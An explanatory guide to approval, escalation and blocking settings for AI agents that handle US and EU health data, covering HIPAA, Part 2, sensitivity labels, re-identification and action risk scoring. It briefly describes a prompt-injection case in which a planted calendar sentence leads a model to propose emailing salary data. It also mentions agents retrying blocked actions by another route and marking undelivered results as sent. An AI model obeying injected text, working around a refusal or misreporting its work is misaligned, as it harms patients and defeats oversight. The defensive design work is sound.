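# Approval and escalation settings for enterprise AI agents that handle health data

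## How agents ask for approval and hand work to people

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and calling software tools. At a hospital, clinic or health insurer, those tools might search patient records, book appointments, send messages or submit claims. Approval and escalation settings determine which actions the agent can take immediately, which need a person's approval first, which it must never take, and which cases go to someone with more authority.

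There is no agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singaporean government guidance for organisations that deploy agents, describes them as usually having some independence to plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal set by a user. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is everything its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it chooses its own way to the goal. Requiring approval reduces autonomy, while removing a tool shrinks the action-space. Removing the tool is arguably more dependable, because an agent cannot misuse a tool it does not have.

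### From request to effect

The language model in an agent relies on other software to run operations. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, sets out the steps. An application gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. Other software, usually the customer's own code, then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. After processing the result, the model either requests another operation or finishes. Approval is possible because the software can wait for it after receiving a request and before running the operation.

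A tool call is an agent's request to read or change something in another system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts reads as well as writes, because both need authorisation even though their consequences differ. That is the right choice for health data, because an agent has to read a record before it can leak it.

Suppose a clinic's agent has to send a patient's latest blood results to her cardiologist. It needs at least three tool calls to find the patient, read the results, and send the message. The clinic may have already prevented the last call by not offering the agent a tool for sending messages. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a server list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover.

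When the model requests a tool on the list, software can check the request against the clinic's rules before anything runs. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, documentation for an agent-building toolkit, gives a typical order of checks. The software first checks whether the call is on the allowed list, then whether it counts as trusted, and runs it if either is true. Otherwise, it asks a person and cancels the call unless they approve it.

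The request then reaches the messaging system, which can still refuse it under its own access controls or request more information first. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to have proper access controls ("must") but only recommends that a human be able to deny tool calls ("should"), and it prescribes no particular way of involving one. A product can therefore follow the standard and still have no approval step.

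Once the messaging system has sent the results, nobody can stop them. People can only read the log and try to repair the damage. A refusal before that point may not end the task, because the model may receive an error message and try another route. A clinic that stops its agent from emailing results should check whether the agent can also fax them.

Surapani and colleagues trace a refused call in a constructed example. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a planted sentence asking the assistant to send the user's salary details to an outside address (an attack known as prompt injection). The model proposes to look up the salary and then email it. The check refuses both calls because the user had delegated only the task of reading a calendar and because the requests came from untrusted text. It does not need to recognise the sentence as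 an attack. Afterwards the user sees what happened and can approve the call once, narrow the agent's permissions or confirm the refusal. Surapani and colleagues think a person should be involved after a firm rule has acted, and should choose from a short list rather than answer an open question about whether to allow something.

### The four tiers

A tier is a class of actions that the organisation treats alike. Four are enough to describe most settings.

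| Tier | What happens to the tool call | When a person finds out | Example in a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run alone | It runs at once and leaves a log entry | When somebody reads the log | Looking up free appointment slots |
| Run and notify | It runs at once and a notice goes to a person | Shortly afterwards | Saving a letter in a doctor's drafts folder |
| Wait for approval | It waits until a person, or a program acting in a person's place, allows or refuses it | Beforehand | Sending the letter to an outside specialist |
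| Block | It never runs | When the work comes back to staff, or from the log | Deleting a patient's record |

Published schemes tend to have three tiers, but the tiers differ. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, uses "autonomous", "notify" and "approve" tiers, and sorts actions by their impact and whether they can be reversed. Mastra's *Tool approvals and permissions*, documentation for another toolkit, uses "allow", "ask" and "deny", with no "notify" tier. The table combines the two schemes.

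The notify tier is the easiest to misuse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that puts an email in the user's drafts folder. The user can still change a draft, but a notice about an email already sent leaves them nothing to decide. AWS describes notify actions only as "medium-risk", which could include actions that can't be undone. IMDA lists sending communications as irreversible, along with making payments and permanently deleting data, so in a clinic the notify tier should probably hold only actions that someone can undo after reading the notice.

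The share of requests in each tier depends on the type of work. IMDA reports the case of Dayos, an automation company that scored every type of internal IT request on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. In this "fully automated" tier, the employee who made the request still confirms the agent's proposal. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. These figures come from one company's IT support, so there is no reason to expect the same split in a hospital. Whether a human can realistically review each step matters there too, though, because an approval step protects no one if nobody has time to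 perform it.

Blocking an action doesn't remove the need for it, either. Somebody at Dayos still makes the security changes.

### Approval and escalation

An approval gate holds a single tool call until a person, or a program acting in a person's place, allows or refuses it. Some gates also let the reviewer correct details of the action before it runs, such as the dose or the recipient, but the same reviewer still makes the decision. AWS recommends that each request show the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the steps taken so far.

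Escalation passes a case to someone with more authority or expertise. The literature does not always distinguish it from approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as routing a decision to a higher authority and suspending the agent until the answer comes. Its example is a human who accepts or rejects a plan, so by this definition every human approval is an escalation. The distinction is still useful because approvals and escalations fail for different reasons and need different remedies. An approval gate fails when the reviewer approves a bad action, perhaps out of approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests accumulate. The remedy is fewer or clearer requests. An escalation fails when the case reaches nobody, or somebody who does not know the answer, and the remedy is a better on-call schedule.

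A rule, the agent itself or a missed deadline can trigger an escalation. A rule might escalate any payment above a set amount. For agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from four other countries, recommends that they stop by default and escalate to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives an example of deadlines in its sample code for approving staff expenses, which sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24 hours, and stops waiting for approval after seven days. Those intervals are reasonable for expenses but dangerously long for a blood test that shows a lethal potassium level.

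Someone must also decide what happens when no reviewer answers. IMDA suggests that the system refuse the action. AWS suggests a second reviewer or a "safe default", but doesn't say what counts as safe. Refusal is safe for a request to release records but may not be for an urgent referral.

### Who sets what

Four parties share control of the settings. The platform's maker builds the controls and chooses the defaults, which apply unless someone changes them. The customer's administrator sets limits for the whole organisation, such as which tools and data agents may use. Each agent's builder, who may be a programmer, a contractor or a nurse, configures it within those limits. The end user answers the agent's prompts.

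Real arrangements are more complicated. IMDA's account of the supply chain also includes the developers of the underlying models and the providers of individual tools, and one organisation can hold several roles. Still, the basic division of duties seems to be widely accepted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, asks developers to build the mechanisms that let an agent pause for human input. It asks the organisations that deploy agents to choose among the forms of oversight and fit them to each action's risk, reversibility and complexity. A hospital cannot leave this second job to its supplier, because the supplier does not know which of the hospital's letters are urgent.

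Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may ask for something the organisation prohibits, and that an organisation may offer a tool that a particular user has no right to use. A receptionist and a consultant who type the same request into the same agent should sometimes get different results.

End users can create lasting approval rules without realizing it. IMDA describes a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent in which permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a system command is permanent for that project or command. A user who thinks they are approving a system command once has also approved future use. Administrators therefore need to decide whether users may grant lasting permissions, and for which actions.

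The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. They also want agents to stop when uncertain. These recommendations are compatible if an agent may add pauses but never skip a required one.

### Privacy harm and clinical harm

An agent that handles health data badly can cause privacy harm or clinical harm. Privacy harm occurs when a person or organisation learns, keeps or uses information about a patient without the right to do so. Clinical harm occurs when a patient's health suffers because care was wrong, late or missing. IMDA similarly lists data breaches and erroneous actions as separate risks, and gives a wrongly booked medical appointment as an example of an error that can affect a patient's health.

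Misdirected files and clinical errors are both hard to undo. Deleting a misdirected file doesn't make the recipient forget what was in it. A clinical error may be easy to correct in the software after it has already affected the patient. For example, restoring last week's dose in the record takes a second, but it does nothing about the tablets the patient has already swallowed. These are reasons for an agent to ask a person before acting.

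Asking for approval takes time, and delay can also injure patients. US health care already has a large approval gate in prior authorization, which requires a doctor to get an insurer's agreement before the insurer will pay for certain treatments. In an American Medical Association survey, 26% of physicians reported that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event, such as hospitalisation, permanent impairment or death, and 95% reported delays to care. Medical Economics (2026) reports from the same survey that 20% of physicians said it had led to hospitalisation, and only 24% thought suitably qualified clinicians were consistently doing the reviews.

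These figures come from an association that campaigns against the practice, and they rely on doctors' own judgement of what caused each event. They count the doctors who have seen such an event, not the share of requests that lead to one. An insurer's cost check also differs from a colleague's approval of an agent's message. A hospital therefore cannot use them to estimate how much harm its own approval gates would do, but they do make it hard to assume that waiting is harmless.

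Holding an action overnight for approval may therefore harm a patient who is waiting for treatment, though it does no harm to privacy. Privacy risk and clinical risk can also come from different data. An agent that summarises psychiatric notes for the patient's own psychiatrist handles some of the most sensitive information the organisation holds, but the risk to the patient's health is modest so long as the psychiatrist knows the case. An agent that changes a dose of blood thinner handles information few patients would mind a stranger knowing, but a wrong dose could kill the patient. If sensitivity alone decided which actions need approval, the summary would be held and the dose change would go ahead without approval.

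Some errors are hard to classify as either privacy or clinical harms. IMDA counts the wrongful modification of sensitive data as a data breach, but if an agent deletes a penicillin allergy from a record, the main risk is to the patient's health. A single call can also cause both kinds of harm. If the blood results in the earlier example go to the wrong doctor, the patient's privacy is breached and the cardiologist doesn't get the results.

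Official guidance differs on how much weight to give data sensitivity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out almost any task involving a patient's record, including the psychiatrist's summary. IMDA treats access to sensitive data as one risk factor among several, along with whether the agent's actions can be reversed and how much error is tolerable in its field. It recommends human approval for edits to sensitive data, and for final decisions in high-risk domains such as health care regardless of how sensitive the underlying data is.

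## Sorting health data by sensitivity

Before a hospital can weigh sensitivity, it has to decide how sensitive each record is. US law provides most of a ranking. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most care providers and the contractors that handle data for them. It covers protected health information (PHI), which is health information that identifies a patient or reasonably could. Some kinds of PHI have extra protection, and some data derived from PHI has less protection than PHI or none.

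| Class | What it contains | Main US rule | Starting point for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified data | Health data that nobody could reasonably link to a patient | Outside HIPAA | Read freely, but check before combining it with other data |
| Limited data set | PHI without names, contact details or record numbers, but with dates and ZIP codes | Research, public health and operations only, under an agreement | Use for the named project only |
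| Ordinary PHI | Most of the medical record, and the bills | No patient authorization needed for treatment, payment or operations | Read what the task needs |
| State-protected PHI | Varies, but often HIV, genetic or reproductive information | The stricter state law applies | Tag by state, and hold disclosures that no written rule covers |
| Part 2 records | Records from specialised addiction programmes | Written consent for most disclosures | Read with consent on file, and send only with the required notice |
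| Separate counselling notes | A therapist's private notes on what a patient said | Specific permission for almost every use | Keep out of reach |

The last column contains suggestions, not legal requirements. The order is also approximate, because a state may protect an HIV test result more strictly than federal law protects an addiction record.

### What belongs in each class

Hospitals can remove health data from HIPAA's coverage in two ways, according to *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The first is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, every date more precise than a year and nearly every place smaller than a state, and to have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. The second is to have a statistical expert determine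 that the risk of identification is "very small", given the other information that the expected recipient could reasonably obtain. An agent with web search and the hospital's appointment book can obtain a lot of such information, so an expert opinion written for a research team may not hold for an agent.

A limited data set leaves out 16 direct identifiers but can keep birth dates, admission dates, towns and ZIP codes. It is still PHI, and the recipient must agree not to identify or contact the patients. A recipient's agent could break that agreement by matching the data against another file, without anyone asking it to.

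HIPAA treats most of a medical record as ordinary PHI, however sensitive, so a diagnosis of psychosis has the same status as a broken wrist. The exception is psychotherapy notes, which the eCFR defines narrowly as a mental health professional's notes on a counselling conversation, stored apart from the rest of the record. Prescriptions, session times, test results and summaries of the diagnosis or treatment plan don't count. The therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment, but almost any other use needs the patient's signed authorization. The psychiatrist in the earlier example could therefore have an agent summarise the ordinary psychiatric record, but not a colleague's separate session notes. The regulation does not address whether an agent may process a therapist's own notes for that therapist. Blocking all agents from psychotherapy notes avoids the question and causes little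 inconvenience.

42 CFR Part 2 ("Part 2") is the federal regulation on records of treatment for substance use disorders. Whether it applies depends on who made the record. It covers only federally assisted programmes that present themselves as providing addiction treatment, including identified units in general hospitals (eCFR). Taking part in Medicare counts as federal assistance. If an emergency doctor notes that a patient is dependent on heroin, the note is usually ordinary PHI, but the same note written by the hospital's addiction unit is a Part 2 record.

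These rules recently became easier to comply with. A rule from HHS, the US health department, which became binding on 16 February 2026, lets a patient sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. A hospital or insurer that receives records under this consent can mostly treat them as ordinary PHI and need not store them separately. Nobody may use the records against the patient in legal proceedings without specific consent or a court order. The American Society of Addiction Medicine (2026) warns that HHS's Office for Civil Rights now enforces Part 2 and can impose civil fines.

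eCFR's *Uses and Disclosures With Patient Consent* also requires each disclosure made with consent to include a written notice of the restrictions, plus a copy of the consent or a clear explanation of its scope. An agent can easily miss these requirements, so it is safer to have the tool that sends the files attach the documents every time.

A refusal can also break the rules. A programme may tell a caller that federal rules restrict addiction records in general, but it may not say that they restrict a named patient's records. An agent that replies "I can't share Mr Ortiz's file because Part 2 protects it" reveals that Mr Ortiz had addiction treatment. An agent blocked from sharing a record should give the same generic message for every patient.

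State law adds further classes of sensitive data. HIPAA generally doesn't override state laws that protect patients more strictly, and Part 2 doesn't override stricter state prohibitions. New York has separate confidentiality rules for HIV-related information. California requires many electronic record systems to be able to separate information about abortion, contraception and gender-affirming care and, with some exceptions, to keep it from people outside the state. A hospital group needs a lawyer's list of these classes for each state where it works, and it can't safely rely on the federal code instead. The code's online edition still prints special rules on reproductive health care, although a Texas federal court struck down most of them on 18 June 2025, as HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Final Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* explains. An agent that answers compliance questions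 from the code could easily treat those rules as still in force.

The European Union has a much flatter scheme. Article 9 of the GDPR, its data protection regulation, puts all health data in one "special category" alongside genetic data, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and several others. It prohibits processing any of them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers processing that is necessary for diagnosis, treatment or the management of health services, if it has a basis in law or a contract with a health professional and the people responsible owe a duty of secrecy. A hospital therefore doesn't need a patient's consent each time someone opens a chart.

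Article 9 of the GDPR does not rank health data by sensitivity, so a record of a sprained ankle and a therapist's private notes fall in the same category, though member states may add conditions for health and genetic data. A limited data set would normally remain special-category data for anyone able to link it back to patients. An organisation that works in both the US and Europe can still use the US classes to set up its agents, as long as it treats all identifiable data in the table as special-category data in Europe.

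### How much an agent may read

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard requires reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what is needed for the purpose. The standard's treatment exemption covers disclosures to a care provider for treatment and a provider's requests for PHI for treatment. When a clinic's agent sends blood results to a cardiologist at another practice for treatment, the clinic does not have to trim them first. When a hospital's own agent reads a chart inside the hospital, that is a "use" rather than a disclosure, and the exemption does not mention uses.

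For uses of PHI, the hospital must decide which categories each group of staff needs and limit access to those. A policy can still let doctors and nurses involved in treatment see the entire record as needed, an example given in HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. According to HHS's FAQ *Minimum Necessary*, staff may use a whole record without justifying each case if written policies document why the purpose of the use requires it.

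The regulation refers to persons in the workforce, and it isn't obvious where an agent fits. The cautious approach is to give an agent no more access than the person it works for, and less where its task is narrower than that person's job. A nurse's booking agent needs names, contact details and appointment types, but not twenty years of clinical notes, even if the nurse is free to read them. Limiting access this way is probably the easiest privacy control to run, since nobody has to review anything.

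HHS had proposed a wider exemption from the minimum-necessary standard, covering disclosures for coordinating an individual patient's care, but left it out of the final rule it issued in November 2026. National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* reports that public comments persuaded the department that the change would erode confidence in the privacy of health information. The rule clarifies that coordinating one patient's care can count as health care operations. An insurer's agent that arranges home visits may therefore share PHI without the patient's authorization, but must still send only what the visiting service needs. Organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply with the rule.

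### Whether each access needs authorization

HIPAA has no general rule requiring explicit authorization every time an agent handles PHI, although sellers of agent software sometimes claim that agents need it. The claim is also ambiguous because "authorization" has several meanings.

Under HIPAA, an authorization is a document the patient signs, stating what information will go to whom, for what purpose and until when. eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations* generally permits hospitals and insurers to use PHI for those three purposes without an authorization. They may ask for the patient's consent but don't have to. The reason, according to HHS's *Uses and Disclosures for Treatment, Payment, and Health Care Operations*, is that a stricter rule would interfere unnecessarily with access to care. "Operations" includes quality reviews, staff training,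 audits and customer service. Most of the work a hospital would give an agent falls within the three purposes.

HIPAA doesn't require an employee to approve each access either, if that is what the sellers mean. According to HHS's guidance, hospitals need not review each use individually, or each routine disclosure. If the sellers mean only that software should check the agent's permissions on every call, that is ordinary access control, which is sensible and takes no staff time.

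Most marketing uses of PHI and any sale of it require the patient's authorization, as do psychotherapy notes. Health insurers (other than long-term care insurers) may not use genetic information for underwriting even if the patient signs an authorization, so that use belongs in the block tier.

HIPAA also requires hospitals to review non-routine disclosures individually, using criteria they have written beforehand. This is the closest the privacy rule comes to an approval gate, and it depends on whether the disclosure is routine, not on how sensitive the data is. A monthly claims file for the same insurer can follow a standing protocol even if it includes sensitive diagnoses. A one-off request from an insurer's fraud team needs individual review, even for a record of a sprained ankle. The regulation doesn't specify who must do the review, but a hospital would be rash to leave it to the agent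 making the disclosure.

A hospital that requires approval every time an agent reads protected health information goes well beyond what HIPAA requires, and its reviewers must click through many requests that have nothing wrong with them. Sensitivity seems more useful for deciding which records an agent can access and where it can send them than for deciding whether a person must approve each step.

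### How software learns a record's class

This only works if software can identify a record's class when the tool call arrives. Most of the special classes depend on facts that may not appear in the text, such as who wrote the note, where the clinic stores it and what the patient signed. The best time to mark a record's class is when somebody creates the record, because those facts are still available.

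In FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, every resource (such as a prescription or test result) can have security tags in its metadata. One kind of tag gives a confidentiality level, such as "normal", "restricted" or "very restricted". Others can give the reason for the restriction, such as HIV or psychiatric care, or an instruction, such as not to pass the record on without consent. A policy engine, which is software outside the agent that checks each tool call against written rules, can use these tags to block the release of a restricted record without having to interpret its text. The tags have no effect unless software enforces them, and a missing tag may mean either that the record is ordinary or that it comes from a system that never tags anything.

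Office documents use a different system, the sensitivity labels in Microsoft's data-protection product, Purview. A sensitivity label is a machine-readable mark on a file or email that can also encrypt it and restrict what people do with it. Data-loss rules can block an item because of its label or its contents. FHIR tags don't automatically become Purview labels, and Microsoft warns that its Copilot chat assistant does not recognise labels or encryption on data that connectors bring in from external sources. A hospital whose agent copies material from the patient record into Word therefore needs someone to write and maintain rules that map FHIR tags to Purview labels.

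Detectors estimate from the words of unmarked text whether it contains something sensitive. Most published error rates are for finding identifiers. Stubbs and colleagues reported that only three of ten teams in a 2014 competition to find identifiers in clinical notes scored above 0.90 on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. In 2020, Norgeot and colleagues reported that their program, Philter, found about 99.5% of identifying details in notes from the University of California, San Francisco. Newer language models may well do better, but a hospital would need to test them on its own notes.

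Removing 99.5% of identifiers still leaves many notes exposed. If a note contains 20 identifiers and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. Misses probably cluster in badly formatted notes, which would mean fewer exposed notes with more missed identifiers in each.

False alarms are the bigger problem for rare classes. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 records are Part 2 records, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 95 Part 2 records and 495 others, so about five in six of its warnings are wrong. If each warning opened an approval request, the false alarms would soon cause approval fatigue.

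Even a better detector can't always classify a record from its text, because an emergency doctor and an addiction unit may write identical sentences, and only the addiction unit's would create a Part 2 record. Detectors are more useful for catching accidents, such as clinical notes pasted into an email to a supplier, than for classifying records.

### When a summary loses its label

Agents often turn labelled records into new text. Microsoft 365 Copilot can copy the highest-priority label from its sources onto what it writes. If it can't apply the label, perhaps because the destination file is read-only, it doesn't add the text. Agent 365 is Microsoft's system for running an organisation's custom agents. As of June 2026, Microsoft stated that new content from these agents does not inherit labels from the source items, so it isn't automatically labelled or encrypted.

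Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent on whether AI outputs inherit the sensitivity labels of their source files. *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs*, a planning guide for administrators, describes inheritance as built in for both Copilot and Agent 365. The product documentation is more specific and more pessimistic, so it is safer to rely on it until a test shows otherwise. An administrator can test this in a few minutes by having the agent summarise a labelled file and checking the label on the summary.

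Suppose a hospital's addiction unit labels a discharge letter "Restricted: Part 2". The label encrypts the letter, and a data-loss rule stops anyone from emailing files with that label outside the hospital. A social worker asks an agent to summarise the letter for a housing application. The agent has permission to open the letter and writes "Ms Reyes attends the Harbour Street programme every weekday morning and is doing well" in a new document that has no label or encryption.

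The social worker then asks the agent to email the summary to the housing office. The data-loss rule finds no label and lets the message through. A rule that inspects the contents might also let it through, since the sentence contains no drug, diagnosis or record number. Anyone at the housing office who reads the email and knows what Harbour Street does will learn that Ms Reyes is in treatment. If she never consented to that disclosure, the hospital has probably broken the law. Even if she did consent, the email lacked the required notice.

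The hospital could set its document-saving tool to give each new document the strictest label among the files the agent has opened. That would have stopped the email. But if the agent opened one addiction letter and forty ordinary files, the tool would mark all the agent's later work as restricted, including the staff rota. If the label also triggered approval, reviewers would mostly see harmless documents such as rotas. Where the platform allows it, the hospital should instead record which files went into each document. Otherwise, the label can limit where a document goes without requiring a person to approve each draft.

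Data-loss rules can also cause clinical harm when they work as intended. Microsoft warns that an Agent 365 agent does not detect when such a rule blocks it. An agent might email a dangerous potassium result to an outside kidney specialist, have the message blocked, and still record in the chart that the specialist has the result, so nobody would follow up. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* advises sending alerts to the agent's owner, but the owner might not read a Friday alert until Monday, which would be too late. The messaging tool should confirm delivery before the agent can mark the task as done.

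Encryption can also cause an agent to miss files without warning the user or the owner. The agent can't open an encrypted file unless the file's label explicitly gives it the right to view and extract the contents. Permission for "all users" in the organisation isn't enough. A doctor could read a summary of a patient's history without knowing that it omits the one encrypted letter that mentions an allergy. Summaries should list the files the agent could not open.

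An administrator may also believe that existing rules cover agents when they don't. Data-loss rules that apply only to users and groups exclude agents without warning, and the reports on those rules omit those agents too. Coverage also differs by product. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* lists full information protection for agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot, data classification and insider-risk monitoring for those in ChatGPT Enterprise, and none of these for those in Anthropic's Claude Enterprise. A hospital that uses Claude needs to enforce its data classes elsewhere, such as in the tools or at the network.

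### When harmless fields identify a patient

Even perfect labels describe one record at a time, but an agent can combine facts from many records. For example, an agent preparing a spreadsheet on missed appointments for an outside consultant might take ZIP codes from the transport system, birth dates from the vaccination list, sex from the ward list and clinic names from the calendar. It might leave out names and record numbers, and none of the four fields would identify a patient on its own.

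ZIP code, birth date and sex are together probably enough to single out most Americans. Latanya Sweeney put the share at 87% in 2000, and Philippe Golle put it at 63% in 2006. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If a ZIP code has 20,000 residents whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 29,200 possible birth dates and, counting two sexes, 58,400 combinations. On average, a resident shares her combination with only 0.34 others (20,000 ÷ 58,400), and the chance that she shares it with nobody is about 71%. Real populations are less evenly spread. If a spreadsheet lists each patient's ZIP code, birth date, sex and clinic, anyone with a list of local residents and their birth dates could put a name to most rows and see from the clinic what each person was being treated for.

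A filter that searches for the identifiers on HIPAA's list would catch this spreadsheet, because the list includes full ZIP codes and exact birth dates. It might miss a row that reads "female, 43, Wyoming, state senator, bipolar disorder", which has no name, identifying number, date or place smaller than a state, but describes at most a handful of people. If the hospital knew that the row pointed to one of them, the row would not count as de-identified under HIPAA, but a filter that only searches for listed identifiers could not detect this.

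A check that examines each tool call separately will pass all four lookups for the spreadsheet, since the agent is allowed to make each one. The combination only becomes visible in the outgoing file. A blunt but workable rule is to treat everything an agent writes after reading PHI as PHI, unless an approved process has de-identified it. This will sometimes restrict harmless output, such as a count of empty beds. Staff who are already allowed to see PHI lose nothing, and for files that leave the organisation the extra caution is probably worth the inconvenience.

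## Sorting actions by risk, including those the law reserves for people

Sensitivity labels rank records, not the actions that people are asked to approve. Suppose a hospital's agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day with six tools. It searches for free appointment slots 900 times, reads 600 medication lists and 40 substance-use records, sends 380 appointment reminders to patients, sends records to outside clinics 50 times, and changes 30 medication orders.

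If the hospital required approval only for specially protected records, staff would review the 40 substance-use reads, most of them for doctors who are treating the patient, but the agent would change 30 medication orders a day without review. If it required approval for every call that touches PHI, staff would see the medication changes, but they would also have to approve 1,070 other calls, mostly lookups. No cut-off in between would help, because a medication list and a medication order contain the same ordinary PHI. A rule based only on the data can't require approval for the order without also requiring it for the list.

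### What makes an action risky

Reversibility is how much of an action's effect on patients someone can undo after noticing a mistake, not just whether the software can undo the action. Correcting a medication order helps only until the patient takes the wrong dose. A clinic can't unsend a reminder, but it can send a correction.

Clinical consequence is the worst harm a patient could plausibly suffer if the action is wrong. A wrongly listed appointment slot leads to an extra phone call, while a misplaced decimal point in a dose can be fatal. The assessment should also include the consequence of waiting, since records for a patient in another hospital's emergency department may be of little use by the next morning.

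The number of patients affected matters because software repeats its mistakes. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a business system that treats an action as riskier if it affects more than 10 records or comes in a batch of more than five. Limits on single calls miss an error that the agent repeats one patient at a time. If the reminder template has the wrong address and nobody notices for three days, the agent sends 1,140 patients to the wrong building without contacting more than one per call. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the key safety variable. It is therefore better to count the patients an error could reach before anyone is likely to notice than the patients affected by each call.

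Destination is where the data ends up. If an agent shows a record to the wrong nurse, the hospital can see that in its own log and speak to the nurse. Once the record is at another clinic, the hospital can ask for its deletion but can't check that it was deleted. The harm from a misdirected file depends on the sensitivity of its contents as well as on who receives it. Even a read may have an outside destination if a supplier hosts the agent's language model, since the record's text then goes to the supplier's computers. The hospital should settle that in its contract before launch, because a reviewer who approves single reads can't do anything about it.

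### Average, maximum or fixed triggers

A hospital still has to use these properties to assign each action a single tier. The table scores each tool from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The scores are judgement calls, and another hospital could reasonably choose different ones.

| Tool | Calls a day | Sensitivity | Reversibility | Patients per call | Destination | Clinical consequence | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
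| Find an appointment slot | 900 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Read a medication list | 600 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Read a substance-use record | 40 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Remind a patient | 380 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Send records to an outside clinic | 50 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Change a medication order | 30 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |

Averaging, the obvious way to combine the scores, works badly. A reminder and a medication change both average 1.8, because the reminder scores higher on reversibility and destination and the medication change scores higher on clinical consequence. If the hospital holds everything that averages 1.8 or more, staff have to approve 380 reminders a day. If it raises the cut-off to 2, only the outgoing records are held, and the agent changes doses without approval. Giving clinical consequence extra weight would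 fix this example, but a single high score affects the average less as a scheme adds dimensions. An action that scores 3 on one dimension and 1 on all the others averages 1.4 across five dimensions and only 1.17 across twelve.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) in effect classifies an agent by its highest score. It scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people an error could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. If there are no 3s, any score of 2 makes the agent medium risk. The framework also calculates an average to separate medium risk from low, but this never changes the result, because an agent with no 2s or 3s has scored 1 on every dimension and so averages 1.

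Liu and colleagues reason that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. Their example decision-support system averages only 1.42 but falls in the top tier because such systems may handle regulated clinical or financial data. Regulated data always scores 3, though, so an agent that only looks up medication lists gets the same tier as one that rewrites them. ARC also rates whole agents, not single actions. The measures it recommends for the top tier include outside validation, continuous monitoring and sometimes a board's approval before launch. ARC is therefore useful for deciding how carefully to vet an agent that handles PHI, but not for deciding which of the agent's calls should wait for approval.

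A hospital could apply the same rule to each action and require approval for anything that scores a 3. In the example, that would hold 500 calls a day: the reminders, the substance-use reads, the outgoing records and the medication changes. The rule doesn't distinguish irreversible nuisances from irreversible injuries.

A maximum rule also depends heavily on single scores. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as executing purchases, payments and claims, yet they give their example a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. A score of 3, for full authority to execute transactions, would move the example from medium to high risk. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective. Because one score that is too low can put an agent in the wrong tier, a second person should check the low scores as well as the high ones.

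Pan and Hou instead give each tool a starting risk level and adjust it for every call. The levels are low (0), medium (1), high (2) and critical (3). A call goes up one level for each risk factor, such as affecting more than 10 records, overwriting published content or being impossible to undo. It goes down one level if it concerns only one record, and another if it stays within the user's own store. Calls that end up at high or critical wait for approval.

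Usefully, this method can treat the same tool differently from one call to the next. In a hospital, a single reminder would run without approval, while a batch of 50 would gain two levels and might have to wait for it. But the reductions are dangerous in medicine. Suppose the medication tool starts at high. An irreversible change adds one level, but the call loses two because it concerns one patient on the user's own ward, so it ends at medium (2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1) and runs without approval. Nearly every dose change would be scored this way. Pan and Hou's design also has a separate setting that marks a tool as needing approval, and a hospital would have to rely on that instead of the arithmetic.

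Pan and Hou report that over four weeks in production, the system handled 1,247 write operations and "escalated" 18.3% of them on average. They use "escalated" to mean that the software raised the risk level, not that a person with more authority took over the case. A rise from low to medium sends nothing to anyone, so 18.3% isn't the share of operations that needed a reviewer.

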